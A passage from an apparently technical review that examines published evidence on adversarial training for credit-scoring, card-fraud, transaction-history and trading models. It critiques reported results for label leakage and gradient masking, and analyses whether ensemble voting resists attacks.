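With six types and ten rounds, the recommended η is about 0.30. If the first network has a loss of 1.0 under FGSM and 0.4 on clean data, FGSM gets about 1.2 times as much weight as clean data in the second round. The final classifier picks one of the ten networks at random for each decision.

Accuracy on the worst of the six types of data rose from 50% to 70%. The accompanying theorem adds little to this result, because its error term after ten rounds is still about 0.60, as large as the loss the method reached. The test also covers only six chosen types of data, and a new attack could easily be worse than any of them.

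A more basic problem is that some of the "misclassifications" could be correct. The label is the grade that Lending Club's algorithm gave the original application, so when an attack lowers the loan-to-income ratio, the platform itself might have given the altered application a better grade. The gradient-based attacks could also change all 44 continuous features, including the applicant's FICO credit score. Sarkar and colleagues suggested that future work study which changes a borrower could really make.

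### Measuring the damage in money

In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) used full adversarial training on a small neural network for predicting default, with fresh PGD attacks at every training step. The perturbation budget was 0.05 on standardised features, half the usual FraudBench budget. The paper, a single-author preprint, does not name its dataset.

Without a defence, ROC AUC fell from 0.735 on clean records to 0.658 under both FGSM and PGD. Baviskar calculated the attack's effect on three measures that banks use for credit risk. Expected loss is the sum, over all loans, of the probability of default times the share of the loan the lender would lose times the amount owed. Value-at-risk at 95% is a loss that the portfolio should exceed only 5% of the time, and expected shortfall is the average loss in those worst cases. Under PGD, expected loss rose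 by 5.1%, value-at-risk by 2.0% and expected shortfall by 0.7%.

These percentages probably don't measure what attackers would cost a lender. The attack pushes every record towards the wrong answer, so it raises the predicted default probability of borrowers who would repay. If most borrowers repay, as in most loan data, the predicted loss for the whole portfolio goes up. Real applicants want a lower default probability. If many of them succeeded, the bank's predicted loss would fall while its actual losses grew, so monitoring predicted loss would not reveal the problem.

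After adversarial training, ROC AUC was about 0.743 on clean records and 0.666 under PGD. Baviskar describes this as recovering a substantial part of the performance lost to the attack, but it is about a tenth. AUC rose slightly on both clean and attacked records, and the gap between them was 0.077 both before and after training.

Adversarial training did improve calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. The average mismatch under attack fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, which would help a lender that uses the predicted probabilities to set interest rates. The preprint also reports lower losses under attack after training, but gives no figures.

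### A score that rises under attack

A much larger set of results came from the University of Twente in September 2026. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) examined whether training against one attack helps against others. They list Schwab and Kriebel's *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Transformer Models in Credit Scoring* (2025) among the credit studies that did not compare several attacks. They also say that Sarkar and colleagues did not use different attacks for training and testing, although their 2018 paper did.

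The Twente study used data on 396,030 Lending Club loans. The researchers trained logistic regression, an ordinary neural network and a transformer, a type of network that weighs the fields of a record against one another. They tested four kinds of alteration. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.1. DeepFool had no fixed budget and searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision threshold. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some values to their minimum or maximum without targeting the model.

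The attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving credit balance, the share of available credit in use, loan purpose and postcode. This is more realistic than attacking the whole record, though a lender would normally get the two revolving-credit fields from a credit bureau. An applicant can still change those fields honestly by paying off a card. Each defended model was trained on 80% clean and 20% attacked records. The ROC AUC results for the transformer were as follows.

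| Training data | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| With all four | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

The attacked score of 0.980 is hard to believe, because it means that after FGSM training the transformer ranks borrowers far better when they are trying to deceive it than when they aren't. A successful defence could bring the attacked score back up to about 0.90, but an attacker who can send in the original application has no reason to make changes that help the model rank borrowers correctly.

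### How the alteration gives away the answer

The undefended transformer correctly approved 84.0% of the loans that borrowers repaid, both on clean records and under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. Under noise, this fell to 80.8%. The model correctly identified 75.9% of defaulted loans on clean records, but only 65.6% under FGSM and 50.5% under DeepFool. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool evidently altered only the records of defaulters, which fits the study's description of attacks that push defaulted loans towards the "fully paid" class.

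Applying FGSM only to defaulters' records fits a lender's main concern, which is bad borrowers who look good, but it means that any altered record in the training data must belong to a defaulter. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers default and the attack changes the revolving balance of those 20 by a recognisable amount. A model that refuses everyone with that change will catch all 20 and refuse no good borrowers, without having learned anything about credit risk. This is label leakage, in which the input contains a clue to the answer that the model wouldn't have in real use.

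The change is probably easy to recognise. The study scales each continuous field from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the whole range. Three-quarters of the borrowers have revolving balances of $19,620 or less, but the largest balance in the raw data is $1.74 million. The study removes some extreme values before scaling, but unless it removes everyone who owed more than about $196,000, a single FGSM step is larger than the entire balance of three-quarters of the borrowers.

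FGSM training also made the transformer worse at identifying defaulters in clean records. Its recall on defaulters fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, which means it approved about 900 more of the roughly 12,300 defaulters in each test set. Niewzwaag and colleagues count the rise in clean accuracy from 82.4% to 84.6% as a favourable result, but overall accuracy doesn't show the drop in recall. Label leakage would produce this pattern, because a model that has learned to treat the alteration as a sign of default also learns to treat its absence as evidence against default.

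The researchers partly recognise the problem. They explain that FGSM and PGD make changes of a fixed size, which the model learns to detect, making altered defaulters easier to separate. They don't mention that good borrowers' records stayed the same, and they still present the result as strong robustness. They say DeepFool training gives "genuine boundary hardening" because DeepFool's changes are small and vary from record to record. That may be partly true, but DeepFool also left good borrowers' records unchanged, and the DeepFool-trained transformer scored slightly higher under DeepFool (0.907) than on clean records (0.903).

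Noise altered both groups, so it is the fairest test of training. FGSM training made performance under noise slightly worse for all three models. Training on noise improved that performance by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.018 for the neural network and 0.015 for the transformer.

### Whether the attacks faced the retrained models

The study doesn't state whether the researchers generated new attacks against each retrained model, but the logistic regression results strongly suggest that they didn't. For a linear model, FGSM moves every mutable field in the direction that lowers the default score, so an attack on the retrained model could only reduce the number of defaulters it caught. Yet the FGSM-trained logistic regression caught 71.0% of defaulters on clean records and 86.8% on attacked ones. The attacked records were most likely made to fool a different model, presumably the undefended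 one. A borrower who probed the retrained model would look for that model's weak points, and these results don't show how many it has.

DeepFool also looks weaker than it should. With no limit on the size of the change, it should get nearly every defaulter accepted, unless the few fields it can alter don't allow a large enough change. The undefended neural network still caught 75.1% of defaulters under DeepFool, compared with 69.8% under single-step FGSM and 77.3% with no attack. An unlimited attack that does less harm than a limited one fails the checks that Athalye and colleagues proposed for detecting such problems.

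The researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US peer-to-peer lender, and found a similar pattern, which they take as a sign that the findings generalise. But using the same protocol would also reproduce its flaw. After FGSM training, the neural network's ROC AUC on Prosper was higher on attacked records (0.811) than on clean ones (0.705).

The Prosper results also cast doubt on the Lending Club data. Clean ROC AUC was about 0.70 on Prosper, against 0.90 on Lending Club. Other work on Lending Club loans reports much lower values than 0.90, and the tabular foundation models discussed below reached 0.71 on LCLD. One difference is that the Twente team gave its Lending Club models the borrower's postcode but used the state for Prosper. If some postcodes in this public copy of the data contain almost only defaulted or only repaid loans, the models could be predicting the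 outcome directly from the postcode. Nobody has confirmed this, but counting defaults by postcode or retraining without the field would settle it quickly. The question matters here because postcode is also one of the fields the applicant may change.

TRADES might have helped with the first problem, since its stability term penalises a model for giving altered records a higher default score. A simpler fix would be to alter good borrowers' applications as well, because people who intend to repay also round up their income.

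### Training against attacks that obey the rules

None of these three studies required the attack to keep related fields consistent, such as a loan and its instalment. It isn't clear whether this matters for the defence. Training on impossible records could waste the model's capacity, or it could make the model less dependent on the fields a realistic attack would use.

In *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on unrealistic adversarial examples protects models against realistic attacks. They studied text classification, botnet detection and malware detection, but not finance. In some cases the unrealistic examples worked as well as realistic ones, and in others they gave only limited protection. A lender would therefore have to test its own model with feasible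 records.

TabularBench, a robustness benchmark by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, allows such a test on LCLD. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports the most recent results with the benchmark's models and training protocol. It uses CAA, the combination of gradient steps and genetic search that keeps records feasible, with an attack budget of 0.5. The defended models were trained against a budget of 0.3. The table gives the percentage of bad loans that five neural networks for tabular data caught.

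| Network | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, CAA | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 5.6 | 74.5 | 69.9 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 63.0 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 10.2 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

This is the best evidence that adversarial training can protect a credit model. TabTransformer and RLN went from almost no protection to catching most bad loans, even though the attack was stronger than the one they trained against. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Gradient steps alone left TabTransformer catching 70.5% of bad loans, and the genetic search, which doesn't use gradients, only lowered this to 69.9%. The attacked scores are also below the clean ones, as expected.

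The other three networks are a warning. VIME barely improved. STG had been by far the most robust of the five with normal training, but after adversarial training it approved five out of six bad loans with no attack at all, and TabNet approved every one. A lender would notice a failure like that before deployment, but the method clearly needs care. (The study's introduction gives 81.5% for the adversarially trained STG, which its own results table contradicts.)

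The study doesn't report how many good borrowers the adversarially trained networks refused, so even its good results are incomplete for a lender. A model can catch more bad loans just by refusing more applicants. TabTransformer's clean score rose from 70.2% to 74.5%, so it may simply have become stricter.

The table also has no adversarially trained tree models, which need a different training method because they have no useful gradients. Under CAA, the share of bad loans caught fell from 67.9% to 10.3% for an undefended XGBoost model and from 64.6% to 27.5% for an undefended random forest.

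### Changing the examples and leaving the weights alone

A tabular foundation model is a transformer already trained on huge numbers of synthetic tables. A lender gives it a new application and up to about 10,000 past loans with their outcomes, called the context. The model predicts the new loan's outcome from those examples, without being retrained. The 2025 study tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Without defences, they caught about 60% of bad loans on LCLD when there was no attack, but only 9.0% and 10.2% under CAA.

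Adversarial fine-tuning changes the model's weights, as in ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights fixed and changes the examples the model is shown. It splits the past loans into five parts, attacks one part while the model uses the other four as context, and puts the altered loans back with their correct outcomes. It does this for each part in turn, making up to 20 passes through all five. Each attack starts from the original loan, so the changes can't build up beyond the budget.

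Changing the context worked much better than fine-tuning. With CAA as the training attack, TabPFNv2 caught 41.2% of bad loans under attack, against 12.0% after fine-tuning. For TabICL, the figures were 39.6% and 20.4%. On clean data, TabPFNv2's ROC AUC fell only from 0.712 to 0.710 and its precision from 33.9% to 33.4%, so it didn't become more robust by rejecting far more applicants. The researchers think changing the context works better because these models rely on it more than on their weights to adapt to a new task.

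The protection depends heavily on the attack used to build the context. With a context built using only the gradient part of CAA, which is faster, TabPFNv2 caught 42.0% of bad loans against that same attack but 14.7% against the full one. A lender that tested the defence only with the attack used in training would have overestimated the model's robustness nearly threefold. Even with the stronger training attack, both foundation models were much less robust than the adversarially trained TabTransformer and RLN.

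## Does adversarial training work on payment fraud, transaction histories and price series?

A loan model scores one application at a time, so an attacker can treat the record as a self-contained list of fields. Most fraud models compare each payment with earlier ones, and a trading model may use a minute of market data for each forecast. The attacker controls only a few of those events, and the firm's software converts them into the model's inputs. Adversarial training has reduced the damage from simulated payment fraud when the training examples were also processed by that software. Research on trading models has concentrated on attacks, with much less work on defence.

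### How one payment changes several features

Suppose a card's owner spent €40 at 10:00 on Monday and €60 at 20:00. At 09:00 on Tuesday, a thief tries to spend €300. The thief chooses the amount and the time, but the model also uses figures that the card issuer calculates from the card's payments over the past 24 hours, including the new one. The table shows what happens if the thief spends only €200, and if the thief also waits until 11:00.

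| | €300 at 09:00 | €200 at 09:00 | €200 at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments in 24 hours | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total in 24 hours | €400 | €300 | €260 |
| Average payment | €133 | €100 | €130 |
| Amount ÷ average | 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.54 |

Waiting two hours changes all four figures, because Monday's €40 payment drops out of the 24-hour window. The total goes down but the average goes up, so the thief can't push every feature in the most useful direction.

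PGD applied directly to these features would ignore the connections between them. It might lower the 24-hour total to €250 while leaving the payment at €300, which is impossible. Other mistakes are harder to catch. A €300 payment with a count of 2 and a total of €340 implies one earlier purchase of €40. But the €40 purchase is older than the €60 one and always leaves the window first, so no choice of time on Tuesday produces this record. Repairing it requires the card's history, whereas a formula was enough to repair the instalment on a loan record.

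### Carrying the attack through the features

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) builds this calculation into training. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Their attack alters only a payment's raw fields, such as amount, time, location and card. The software then updates the engineered features, which are counts, totals and ratios derived from those fields, before the model scores the payment.

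The researchers first train an ordinary model on clean data. They then attack a share of the fraudulent payments in the training set and replace the originals with the altered versions, still labelled as fraud. Next, they add trees to the model to correct its mistakes and run new attacks on separate validation data. They repeat this cycle until the model stops improving on attacked payments.

The model is a set of gradient-boosted trees, so the attack can't follow a gradient with respect to the payment. It uses a greedy search that tries a range of values for every field, makes the single change that lowers the fraud score most, and then repeats. This gives tree models a form of adversarial training.

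Some features are easy to update exactly. If a card's total for the past hour is 1,200, including a payment of 100, halving that payment makes the total 1,150. Moving a payment in time is harder, because different payments then fall inside each window, and recalculating everything at every step of the search would take too long. The Feedzai team used two approximations:

- For large groups, such as all of a shop's payments in a month, the software looks up the average value at the new time. One payment hardly affects it.
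- For small groups, such as the payments on one card, a regression model predicts the new values from the payment's original features and the length of the delay.

The team dropped the features that these regression models predicted badly, and the fraud model performed about as well without them.

Each attack also has a budget. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts about how hard each change would be and turned the answers into costs, which they describe as illustrative.

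| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The largest changes together use 100 points. A budget of 30 points allows any change to the amount plus a false location, but not a different card. A budget of 65 allows a different card, with 16 points left over. Unlike the dollar prices that Kireev and colleagues used, these points can't be used to tell whether an attack would make a profit.

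### What the 30% and the 7% measure

The Feedzai data came from a payment network and contained about 34 million online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The real rate would be lower, because the sample kept every card with fraud but only 5% of the others. The LightGBM model used about 250 engineered features from a production system. The team trained it on ten weeks of data, validated it on the next four and tested it on the six after that.

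"Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation" reports that adversarial training prevents a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks and lowers performance by less than 7% when there is no attack. Both figures refer to partial ROC AUC, not to money or the number of frauds stopped. This metric is the area under the part of the ROC curve where the model wrongly flags no more than 1% of honest payments. Fraud teams can investigate only so many alerts, so the rest of the curve matters little to them.

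The undefended model had a partial AUC of 0.42, where 1 is perfect, and caught 58% of fraud when it wrongly flagged 1% of honest payments. A 30% drop from 0.42 would leave about 0.29. Adversarial training lowered partial AUC on clean test data by 4% to 7%, which would leave 0.39 to 0.40. The drop was largest for models trained against the strongest attacks. Under very strong attacks, the undefended model did no better than guessing.

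Adversarial training would make a bank's model perform worse on payments that haven't been adapted to evade it, and would help only when fraudsters do adapt them. If training removed the whole 30% loss, the benefit would outweigh the harm once the share of adapted frauds passed a threshold somewhere between 13% and 23%. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the right choice depends on how often such attacks happen, which the study doesn't estimate.

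The robustness figures may also be too high. The final test used new attacks, but they apparently came from the same kind of search as those in training, and the tabular foundation models showed how much this can overstate robustness. Label leakage is also possible, since the attack alters only fraudulent payments. An altered payment may have estimated features where a legitimate one has exact values, so the model could learn to recognise the estimates.

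Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole result. Each search attacked the current model and kept only changes that lowered its fraud score, so it would have discarded any change that made fraud easier to spot. Adversarial training also helped in tests where the attack didn't change the time, and most updates in those tests were exact.

The attack is also limited to changing one payment at a time. A thief could make several small purchases first so that a large one looks more normal, and Feedzai's method doesn't cover this.

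### Fraud that ends up in the training data

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) studied a longer campaign against online banking. The simulated attacker has access to the accounts of thirty customers, for instance through malware, and can see their past transfers. The attacker writes new transfers that copy each customer's usual amounts and hours, and tests them on a substitute model. If the substitute rejects a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount until it is accepted, and only then sends it to the bank.

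If the bank's model flags a fraudulent transfer, the bank protects that customer and the attacker gets nothing more from the account. If the model misses it, the bank records the transfer as legitimate and retrains the model on those records every week or two. The campaign therefore begins as evasion and turns into poisoning. After each success, the attacker tries larger sums, which the retrained model is more likely to accept.

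The researchers used about 476,000 transfers by 58,508 customers of an Italian bank in 2014 and 2015. The legitimate transfers were real, but nearly all the frauds were artificial. They trained the attacker's substitute model on older transfers from the same bank, which probably made it a better substitute than a real criminal would have.

The defence adds artificial frauds to the bank's training data. It takes a genuine transfer, keeps the amount and time, changes the recipient's account and the internet connection details, and recalculates the aggregates from the customer's history. If the bank's current model accepts the altered transfer, the defence labels it as fraud and puts it in the training data in place of the original. The idea is that a careful thief can copy a customer's habits but still has to send the money somewhere new, usually from another device.

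This is looser than the objective behind ordinary adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst possible change. It also needs no gradients, so the team could use it with all six of their detection systems.

### What "up to 100%" refers to

The Milan paper reports that the defence reduced the total money stolen by up to 100% in a simulated poisoning campaign of about two months, where the attacker had limited knowledge of the bank's system. This doesn't mean that adversarial training blocks every evasion attack.

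The table gives the average amount stolen per campaign, in thousands of euros, when the bank retrained every two weeks. A black-box attacker worked from the substitute, and a white-box attacker had an exact copy of the bank's model.

| Bank's model | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, defended | White-box, no defence | White-box, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
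| Support vector machine | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |

Most of the simulations where the attacker stole nothing used XGBoost. In those simulations, the defended model caught the first fraudulent transfer from every victim, so no fraud entered the training data and the poisoning never started.

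Adversarial training had a less dramatic effect on evasion. Over the black-box campaigns, the share of submitted frauds that got past the model fell from about 70% to 6.5% for XGBoost, but only from 79% to 51% for the neural network. A white-box attacker sends only transfers that the copied model has already accepted, so with one exception every transfer still got through. Against this attacker, the defence helped by forcing them to take smaller amounts or give up on some victims.

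The defence did much less once the poisoning was under way. Against the support vector machine, the greediest black-box attacker increased its weekly takings by an average of 105% without the defence and 204% with it. The defence still reduced the total stolen by 91%, because far fewer customers lost money. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that their method works mainly against the first evasion attempts, and that a different approach may be needed afterwards. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 survey of financial AI still lists manipulation that persists across model updates as an under-explored problem.

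The last model in the table hardly benefited. Against the most cautious black-box attacker, its losses rose by 31.89%, from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction gives the same 31.89% as the low end of a range of reductions, but the results show that it was an increase.

Adversarial training also increased false alarms by between 13% and 83%, depending on the model. A bank that wrongly flagged 5% of honest transfers would instead flag between 5.7% and 9.1%, which would mean many more phone calls for the bank and blocked payments for its customers.

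### Why standard adversarial training failed in the same test

The Milan researchers also trained their neural network with ordinary FGSM examples, which alter the aggregated features directly. Compared with no defence, the black-box attacker stole 13% more and the white-box attacker 6% less. The campaigns used different randomly chosen victims, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The team's own method, applied to the same network, reduced the amount stolen by 57% and 35% respectively.

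This is the most direct evidence that the way raw fields are turned into features matters. FGSM produced changes that didn't resemble the frauds the attacker was sending. But the comparison covers only one model, and the Milan defence had an advantage because its designers knew how the attack worked and built their artificial frauds to resemble it.

Thefts in which the thief takes over a payment on the victim's own device would be harder to detect, because the recipient changes but the connection doesn't. Many of the artificial frauds differ from genuine transfers in both. The researchers modelled this type of theft when they created the bank's ordinary fraud data, but their defence focuses on thieves who log in from elsewhere. They leave attacks designed specifically against the defence for future work. Their white-box attacker knew the defended model but still chose amounts and times by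 the same rules.

Biarese's later thesis from the same university, *AdvBench* (2022–23), adapted five more attack algorithms to this banking simulation, four of them based on gradients. The attacker stole far less with the gradient attacks than with attacks that rely on the substitute's outputs, except when the attacker knew everything about the bank's system. This fits Lunghi's complaint that borrowed attacks are poorly suited to card fraud.

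More recent work on public data adds little so far. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Robust Fraud Detection in Financial Systems* (Kapdi, 2026), a master's project at San José State University, tested five types of model against ten types of attack on the IEEE-CIS payments. Performance collapsed, and Kapdi reports that training with TRADES, which penalises changes in a model's output, improved robustness significantly. The abstract gives no figures for the improvement and no limits on which fields the attacker could alter. Those limits matter on IEEE-CIS, where freezing the immutable fields removed nearly all of the feasible flips in FraudBench.

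### Adding purchases to a customer's history

Some banks feed a customer's transactions to a neural network in chronological order, without first turning them into totals and averages. This removes the problem of keeping aggregates consistent, but it also lets customers influence the result by making additional purchases.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four datasets from financial institutions. The networks predicted a customer's age group in two datasets, whether a customer would leave the bank in the third, and whether a borrower would default in the fourth. None was designed to detect fraud. Each transaction had an amount and a merchant category, such as a pharmacy or a cash machine.

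The more realistic attacks only add purchases to the end of the history, because a customer can't rewrite past ones. One version starts with random purchases and uses FGSM to choose better categories. The network represents each category as a vector, a list of numbers, so the attack moves that vector in the direction that raises the loss and then picks the real category closest to it. Another version, called Sampling Fool, uses a language model trained on transactions to generate plausible purchases and keeps those that best fool a substitute network.

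Adding two purchases changed most predictions in one of the age datasets. The paper presents this as a fall in accuracy from 0.663 to 0.12, but its formula measures the share of predictions that stay the same, whether or not they were correct. The 0.12 would therefore mean that 88% of predictions changed, though another measure in the same results implies 78%. In the credit-default data, adding six purchases changed 56% of predictions.

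These attacks were black-box, but the substitute was the same type of network as the target. With a different type of substitute, one of the attacks that added two purchases changed only 18% of predictions in that age dataset, down from 75%. In the other age dataset, the same change made the attack slightly more effective, so a bank can't count on an unusual network design for protection. Keeping the added purchases cheap made little difference to the attack, because the network relied mostly on the merchant categories.

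Fursov and colleagues did adversarial training by adding altered histories with the correct labels and continuing to train the network. About 15,000 altered histories were enough to make it robust to most of the attacks individually, though Sampling Fool could still succeed. That is a large number for the dataset they show, which has 6,886 customers. The researchers say the results on the other datasets were similar.

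They also trained a separate detector to tell altered histories from real ones. Half the histories in its test were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Leaving the bank | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, adds purchases | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Sampling Fool, adds purchases | 0.998 | 0.986 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| FGSM, replaces purchases | 0.493 | 0.946 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
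| Sampling Fool, replaces purchases | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.422 |

The detector did worst against an attack that replaces purchases already made, which ordinary customers couldn't do. It caught nearly all the attacks that add purchases. FGSM attacks were detectable because they repeatedly used the same few merchant categories.

Even 99% accuracy would be less impressive in a bank, where altered histories are presumably rare and most of the alarms could be false. The test also used the kinds of attack the detector had trained on. A borrower who knew about the detector could look for purchases that fool both networks, and it would be much stronger evidence if the detector still caught those attacks.

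### Better forecasts and protection from manipulation

In market forecasting, adversarial training can have a purpose unrelated to attackers. Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Stock Movement Prediction with Adversarial Training*, used it to make forecasts less sensitive to random price movements. During training, they added small worst-case changes to the network's internal summary of recent prices. They wanted better predictions on ordinary market data, and improving those predictions doesn't show that the model would resist a trader who manipulates the market.

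Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, examined that kind of manipulation. Their models used one minute of data to predict whether a stock's price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The data came from the order book, the exchange's list of offers to buy and sell. For each moment, the researchers reduced the ten best prices on each side to one average, weighted by the number of shares:

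average = Σ(price × shares) / Σ(shares)

Suppose buyers want 1,000 shares at $9.00 and sellers offer 1,000 at $9.02. The average price, weighted by shares, is $9.01. An attacker can't edit that average directly, but can raise it to $9.012 by offering another 500 shares at $9.02. The exchange publishes the new offer, and every trading program that follows the stock receives it.

Those 500 shares are worth $4,510, and someone might buy them. The attacker therefore needs capital to back every order and risks trading at a bad moment. An order can also stay in the book and affect later averages until someone trades at that price. The study simulates this lasting effect, much as Feedzai updates its totals when a payment is changed.

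The direct cost averaged under $1 per attack before transaction fees, because few orders led to trades within the minute and price movements helped the attacker about as often as they hurt. Goldblum and colleagues therefore limited the capital for each attack to $100,000, rather than limiting its cost. Against a neural network for Ford shares, successful attacks needed about $24,000 in capital on average and cut accuracy from 36.6% to 7.2%. Random orders worth over $2 million cut it only to 33.1%, about the accuracy of guessing.

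That attacker had impossible advantages, including full knowledge of the model and of how the market would move during the minute. The researchers also used a substitute model to prepare a fixed sequence of orders in advance, and tried it on new Ford data. The sequence produced the forecast the attacker wanted in 40% of the eligible cases against one type of network, but only 12% against a linear model. The orders made up about 0.8% of the shares in the book.

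The network that this transferred attack fooled most often had looked the most robust of the three Ford models under the direct gradient attack. The researchers suspect gradient masking, so a test of adversarial training for trading models would also need to include transferred attacks.

Some stocks are harder to manipulate. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them were traded. Because the attacker has to order whole shares, they could not easily make small adjustments to the average, and even the direct attack reduced accuracy by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

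The experiments replayed historical data, so other traders couldn't react to the false orders as they might in a real market. The models were also simple and barely beat guessing. Placing orders to create a false impression of supply or demand, known as spoofing, is illegal in the United States, and the capital limit doesn't account for this legal risk.

Goldblum and colleagues did not test a defence, but their simulator can calculate how a change in the orders affects the forecast, so a firm could in principle use it for adversarial training, with a limit on capital in place of ε. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) tested several protections against a related attack, in which someone manipulates the data stream that trading programs receive, and found they had limitations.

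## Does voting among several models stop an attack?

Voting combines the answers of several models, so an attacker has to find one altered record that fools most of them. This helps if the models fail under different changes, but models trained on the same loans or payments often fail under the same ones. Several published tests of voting used attacks built for only one of the models.

### Counting decisions or averaging scores

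In hard voting, each model makes its own decision and the majority wins. In soft voting, the firm averages the models' scores and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose three models score a payment 0.7, 0.7 and 0.0 for fraud, and the threshold is 0.5. Hard voting blocks the payment by two votes to one, but the average is 0.47, so soft voting approves it. If the scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, hard voting approves the payment, but the average is 0.57, so soft voting blocks it.

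Soft voting uses more information, because a score of 0.9 counts for more than a score of 0.51. But this also means one badly fooled model can outweigh two sound ones, as in the first example.

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) also describes a stricter rule, unanimity, which accepts an answer only if every model gives it. A card issuer could approve a payment automatically when all three models classify it as honest and send the rest to an investigator. This produces more false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, and the three rarely flag the same ones, the issuer has to check about 3% of honest payments.

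### When a majority helps

Suppose an altered payment fools each of three models with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If an attack fools each of three models independently with probability p, it fools the majority with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.3 this is 0.216, so the vote is safer than a single model. For p = 0.6 it is 0.648, so the vote is worse. Adding models strengthens both effects, and with five the figures become 0.163 and 0.683. Voting therefore doesn't help when an attack fools each model more than half the time, even if the models are independent.

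If the models' mistakes aren't independent, how many frauds the vote misses depends on how those mistakes overlap. Suppose three models each miss 30 of 100 altered frauds. If they all miss the same 30, the majority vote also misses 30, so it does no better than a single model. If no fraud gets past more than one model, the vote catches all 100. In the worst case, 45 frauds each get past exactly two models, and the vote misses all 45, more than any single model does.

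### Why one change fools several models

The lender from the earlier example refused an applicant with income −0.2 and debt ratio +0.2, then accepted the same applicant after each value changed by 0.1. Suppose the lender adds two more logistic regressions, trained on other samples of its loans, and all three models have a constant of −0.30.

| | Income weight | Debt weight | z, original | z, altered |
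|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | −1.2 | +0.8 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Second model | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Third model | −1.4 | +0.6 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The same two changes reverse all three decisions. The models' weights differ, but their signs agree because people with higher incomes and lower debts repay more often. Any accurate model trained on these two fields will learn roughly this relationship, and an applicant who exaggerates income exploits it in every model at once. Averaging the three z scores doesn't help, since the result is identical to the first model, a linear model with weights of −1.2 and +0.8.

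Attacks transfer from the attacker's substitute to the real model because the two have learned similar patterns. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, tested transfer between two very different types of model using the public card data in which 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. They attacked a logistic regression with FGSM, and its recall on fraud fell from 0.92 to 0.56. They then submitted the altered records that had fooled it to a random forest trained on the same data, and report that the attack remained effective.

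The test is small and favours the attacker. The test data has only about 98 frauds, so the fall in recall represents about 35 altered payments. The attack moved each field by 2.2, including 28 anonymised fields that a card thief can't set directly. Larger changes did no further damage, which is suspicious because a large enough FGSM step should get every fraud past a linear model. Fok and colleagues suggest that very large changes may no longer affect the classification. Gradient masking is a likelier cause, because FGSM can't alter a record whose fraud probability rounds to exactly 1.

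A real card thief may also struggle to build the substitute. *FRAUD-RLA* points out that this usually takes a labelled set of fraudulent and honest payments, which outsiders can rarely get.

Using a different type of model doesn't reliably prevent an attack from transferring. Fursov and colleagues found that it helped on one of their transaction datasets but not on another.

### Attacking the vote itself

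An attacker who knows about the vote can attack the combined model directly, rather than attack one member and hope that the result fools the others. A soft vote among neural networks is a larger network whose gradient is the average of the members' gradients, so PGD works on it unchanged. A query attack uses only the combined score, so the attacker doesn't need to know that there are several models.

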